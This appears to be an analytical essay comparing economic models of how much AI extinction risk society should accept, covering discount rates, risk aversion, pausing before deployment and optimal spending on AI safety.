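In the first model of Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma*, society can run a powerful AI for as many years as it likes. Each year of use raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% risk of extinction. For simplicity, all the growth and risk occur at the start, and survivors' consumption then stays constant forever.

If v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, society should keep the AI running until

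v = g/h

where g is the growth it brings and h is the yearly hazard. Here g/h is 10. For an average American v is about 6 today, and it rises as people get richer. How quickly it rises depends on η:

| η | Years of running the AI | Consumption afterwards | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

If the hazard is 2% a year, g/h is only 5, so Americans should never switch the AI on, whatever the value of η. Jones acknowledges that he made up both hazard rates.

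Poorer people should accept more risk, because an extra dollar does them more good. If η is 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American has a v of 2.5 and should accept a hazard of up to 4% a year, compared with 1.7% for the average American.

The discount rate doesn't appear in the rule, because the riches and the loss are both immediate and permanent.

### When people would get richer anyway

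The discount rate matters once the economy can grow without AI. Tom Houlden's post *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* changes Jones's model so that growth and risk unfold over time and consumption grows by 2% a year whenever the AI is off. With η close to 1, the best length of time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15.

A calculation with η at exactly 1 gives the same 15 years at a discount rate of 4%. At 2%, society should run the AI for ten years, and at 1% it shouldn't run it at all. A patient planner gives more weight to distant generations, who will be rich in any case, so they have less reason to gamble on making everyone rich now.

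Jones's second model has the same feature. Launching AI brings a single immediate risk of extinction, and growth is 2% without AI. The planner adds up everyone's welfare, including that of people not yet born, so the effective discount rate, R, is pure time preference minus population growth. Jones sets R at 2%. If AI raises growth to 10%, the highest acceptable risk of extinction is 35% with η just above 1, 4.9% with η at 2 and 1.9% with η at 3.

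Even unlimited riches, starting at once, would justify a risk of only 7.1% with η at 2. Jones's formula for that limit can be written as

[1/(1 + (η − 1)v)] × [R/(R + (η − 1)g)]

where g is now growth without AI. The first factor is the earlier limit of 14%, which assumes that consumption would otherwise stay at today's level forever. The second allows for the growth that people would have had anyway. With R and g both at 2%, it halves the acceptable risk. As R approaches zero, the acceptable risk does too, because being rich early is only a temporary advantage.

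### Longer lives reverse the effect

Jones then supposes that AI also halves the death rate, from 1% a year to 0.5%. The acceptable risk for unlimited riches jumps from 7.1% to 30%. These are the figures with η at 2. Jones gives those for 0.55% and 2%, and the rest are calculated from his formula:

| Effective discount rate without AI | Riches only | Riches and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|
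| 0.55% | 3.1% | 91% |
| 1% | 4.8% | 52% |
| 2% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3% | 8.6% | 24% |
| 5% | 10% | 19% |

A higher discount rate raises the acceptable risk in the middle column and lowers it in the last one. Jones holds the birth rate constant, so fewer deaths make the population grow half a percentage point faster forever, which lowers the effective discount rate by the same amount. Lowering that rate from 2% to 1.5% makes a steady stream of welfare worth a third more, while lowering it from 0.55% to 0.05% makes the stream worth eleven times as much.

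So the 91% figure comes mostly from population growth. Jones thinks the extra population growth isn't essential, and gives another example in which the same number of people are born each year and live twice as long. A planner who doesn't discount would then accept a 50% risk, but this result still relies on having twice as many people alive at once. If birth rates fell enough to leave population growth unchanged, longer lives would add nothing in Jones's model, and the limit would go back to 7.1%.

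The table can also describe a planner who counts only people alive today. The effective rate is then δ plus the death rate, with no adjustment for births, as in Bostrom's model. When δ is 1%, the effective rate is again 2%, so this planner should accept the same 30%. With no pure time preference, the figure is 52%. People alive today gain from living longer regardless of how many children others have.

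Jones notes that his planner treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, and that many people would disagree. If the chance of extinction is worse, the limits on acceptable risk should be lower in every case.

### Pausing first

In Jones's model, the planner cannot make the AI safer. Houlden lets society pause before switching the AI on, and assumes that the hazard falls by about 10% for each year of the pause. The first version of Houlden's post found that a pause was worthwhile only if safety improved quickly and either η or the discount rate was low. In August 2025, Houlden announced that the code had been stopping at local optima instead of finding the best pause overall, and that with corrected code, some pause is best in more cases.

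The case with η at 2 can be solved directly. Suppose the AI brings 30% growth while it is on, the hazard starts at 1% a year and the economy grows at 2% whenever the AI is off. These results are calculations, not Houlden's figures:

| Discount rate | Best running time if the AI must start now | Best pause | Yearly hazard after the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Never start | 53 years | 0.005% |
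| 1% | 1.1 years | 24 years | 0.09% |
| 2% | 2.4 years | 14 years | 0.24% |
| 4% | 3.4 years | 5 years | 0.59% |

The pause is ten times as long at the lowest discount rate in this range as at the highest. A planner who discounts at 0.1% should reject the AI if pausing is impossible, but should be glad to use it in fifty years.

As Houlden points out, the hazard is unlikely to fall unless people invest in safety during the pause, and a slower fall would change all of these dates.

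### Why one model accepts 45% and another 0.28%

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner weigh the faster growth that an AI takeover could bring against the chance that the AI has goals that lead to extinction. With a discount rate of 3%, an η of 1.5 and growth of 30% instead of 1.75%, they find that an immediate risk of extinction is acceptable only below 0.28%. (One sentence of the paper gives 0.0028%, but the table and the later discussion both have the larger figure.)

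With everything else the same, the limit falls from 45% when η is 1 to about 0.001% when η is 2. Jones's limits also fall as η rises, but by much less.

Most of the difference comes from how much each model assumes life is worth. Growiec and Prettner set welfare to zero at a minimum level of consumption, which they scale to 1. Their results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times that minimum, so life would stay worth living until consumption fell to roughly a dollar a year. With η at 1.5, a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's model. For someone who consumes $40,000 a year, that is $17 million for each year of life.

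The last column below repeats their calculation for η at 1.5 but uses Jones's value of life. The other figures are Growiec and Prettner's own:

| Discount rate | η = 1 | η = 1.5 | η = 1.5 with Jones's value of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 88% | 0.08% | 4.3% |
| 1% | 69% | 0.22% | 12% |
| 3% | 45% | 0.28% | 16% |
| 5% | 34% | 0.28% | 16% |

At a 3% discount rate, changing the value of life raises the limit from 0.28% to 16%, and no change in the discount rate in the table has nearly as large an effect. When η is 1, the two models differ much less, because a year of life is then worth about 11 years of consumption on Growiec and Prettner's scale.

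Jones at least bases his value of life on how people behave. Someone who thinks humanity's survival is worth far more than that behavior suggests could defend a limit of 0.28% or lower, but they should argue for that higher value openly. In Growiec and Prettner's model, the higher value results from the choice of where to set zero on the utility scale.

The table also shows that whether a lower discount rate raises or lowers the acceptable risk depends on η. With η at 1, welfare has no ceiling, so the gap between the fast and slow economies keeps widening and a more patient planner accepts more risk to get on the fast path. With η at 1.5, both economies approach the same welfare ceiling and AI mainly gets people there sooner, so a more patient planner accepts less risk. Growiec and Prettner write that a more patient population accepts more immediate risk, but their table shows this only for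 the lower values of η.

### Extinction that comes later

The discount rate matters much more if AI causes extinction after a delay. In another of Growiec and Prettner's scenarios, AI brings 30% growth and then kills everyone on a known date. With η at 1.5, their planner should accept this bargain if the date is at least:

- 118 years away at a discount rate of 5%
- 196 years at 3%
- 613 years at 1%
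- 3,567 years at 0.2%

The 196 years and the 0.28% are nearly the same result. At a 3% discount rate, welfare 196 years from now counts for 0.28% as much as welfare today, so certain extinction in 196 years is about as bad as a 0.28% risk of extinction now. A planner who discounts welfare at this rate has to treat certain extinction in two centuries as less bad than a 1% risk of extinction this year, though few people who would refuse the 1% risk would agree to the certain extinction.

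Another scenario involves AI that starts with good goals but isn't *corrigible*, meaning that people can't correct those goals when they prove mistaken. If the mistake would kill everyone after fifty years, and there is also a 0.003% risk of immediate extinction, the planner should accept up to a 1.2% chance that the AI is of this kind. At a discount rate of 0.2%, the limit falls to 0.08%.

Growiec and Prettner also let the yearly extinction hazard rise with consumption. If the hazard rises without limit, even slowly, extinction eventually becomes certain, and with η at 1.5 their planner should refuse the technology at every discount rate they tried. If the hazard levels off instead, then with a 3% discount rate and 30% growth, the planner can accept the technology only if the hazard stays below about 0.009% a year. At a 0.2% discount rate, that threshold is about fifty times lower.

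### Going faster to spend less time in danger

Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer a reason besides impatience to move quickly, and it should appeal even to someone with a δ of zero. Suppose danger depends on a society's level of technology, and society has to pass through a stage where the hazard is 0.1% a year. Getting through that stage in ten years instead of twenty reduces what it adds to the summed hazard from 2% to 1%.

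The total hazard at each level of technology is the yearly hazard at that level divided by the speed of progress. Catastrophe is eventually certain at any speed if the danger never fades as technology advances. If the danger fades fast enough, faster progress lowers the total hazard by reaching safety sooner. Stopping forever at a dangerous level is the worst choice for long-run survival.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner then add their planner, who trades consumption for safety. When society is poor, the planner gives up little consumption, and the hazard rises as technology advances. As society gets richer, an extra dollar of consumption matters less and the future is worth more, so the planner spends more on safety. If η is above 1, the hazard eventually falls fast enough that humanity may survive indefinitely. They call this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve."

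In the worked example, δ is 2%, η is 1.5 and growth is 2%. The hazard is 0.1% a year today and starts to fall in about 25 years, and humanity has a 65% chance of long-term survival. A sudden jump to the technology of ten years from now raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. The gain is small for so large a jump, but people who want to slow technology down usually assume that such a jump would lower the chance of survival.

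Impatience has the opposite effect in the same model, because it makes the planner spend less on safety. With the example's parameters, doubling δ from 2% to 4% eventually raises the hazard at any given level of technology by about 74%. An impatient planner and a very patient one might therefore both favor faster progress but would disagree about how much to spend on safety.

The argument for speed depends on several conditions. Safety has to advance along with everything else. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures improve on a fixed timetable while dangerous technology speeds up, and the chance of survival drops from positive to zero. People fear something similar from a race between AI companies. Governments also have to respond sensibly to growing danger, and bad enough policy can reverse the result. If η is 1 or less, catastrophe is eventually certain in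 Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, and if η is below 1, faster progress can bring it forward.

The biggest exception is danger that comes from the pace of progress. Doubling the speed halves the time spent at each stage. If it also doubles the yearly hazard, total risk stays the same, as in Jones's models, but if it quadruples the yearly hazard, total risk doubles.

A planner who spends the right amount on safety can weaken this exception, since faster progress gives more reason to be careful. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that their formula may understate the cost of guarding against several dangers at once. Some safeguards, such as testing wastewater for new viruses, can cover many risky experiments for the cost of covering one, but others, such as safety equipment, must be bought for each laboratory.

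Much of the danger from AI probably depends on the pace of development, because a company that develops a new model every few weeks has little time to study the last one. The argument for speed applies better once dangerous systems are in use and society is waiting for defenses against them. Even then, it favors speeding up the defenses more than building stronger systems.

### How much to spend on safety

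In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones assumes that AI will arrive and asks what people should pay to make it safer. His baseline is a 1% risk of extinction over the next ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. He gives no weight to future generations.

The best policy is still to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000, more than a year's GDP per person. Jones compares this with the COVID-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP when they faced a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

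Nobody knows how well safety spending works, so Jones also ran ten million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending and the value of life. On average, the best level of spending was 8.1% of GDP. In a third of the runs, the best level was zero, usually because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

Jones fixes the yearly discount rate at about 1%, but his equation is easy to solve for other rates while keeping the value of a life at $10 million. The best level of spending on reducing AI risk is about 17% of GDP at a rate of 0.1%, and a little under 12% at 5%. If planners instead count as many future people as are alive today, and value each of their lives at twice the remaining life of a typical adult today, the best level of spending rises from 15.8% to 29.5%.

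The discount rate matters so little because the danger is close and the $10 million already includes people's own impatience. Growiec and Prettner's figures also show that the rate matters less for near risks than for distant ones. With η at 1 and 30% growth, their planner would give up 88% of consumption every year to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction if the discount rate is 3%, and 81% if it is 5%. To prevent certain extinction in a hundred years, the same planner would give up 92% at 3% but only 27% at 5%.

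People who disagree sharply about δ can therefore still agree to spend far more on safety. It is harder for them to agree to wait decades, because that decision depends much more on δ and on whether future people count.

### The models compared

The results below use each model's baseline, or a middle case where it has several. The figures for Houlden's model are calculated with η = 2, and those for Bostrom's assume a launch risk that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year.

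| Model | Who counts | Discount rate | Extinction risk accepted | Effect of a higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, choosing how long to run AI (η = 2) | Constant population, forever | Any | 4% | None |
| Jones, unlimited riches (η = 2) | Present and future people | 2%, net of population growth | 7.1% | More risk |
| Jones, unlimited riches and half the death rate (η = 2) | Present and future people | 2%, net of population growth | 30% | Less risk |
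| Houlden, with the best pause | Constant population, forever | 2% | 1.5%, after 14 years | Shorter pause, more risk |
| Growiec and Prettner, η = 1 | Present and future people | 3% | 45% | Less risk |
| Growiec and Prettner, η = 1.5 | Present and future people | 3% | 0.28% | More risk up to about 3%, then little change |
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner | Present and future people | 2% | 35% over all future years | Less safety spending, more risk |
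| Jones, spending on safety | People alive today | 1% | 0.67% left after spending | Slightly less spending, more risk |
| Bostrom, choosing a launch date | People alive today | 0% | 19%, after 9.4 years | Less risk if life only gets longer, more if it also gets much better |
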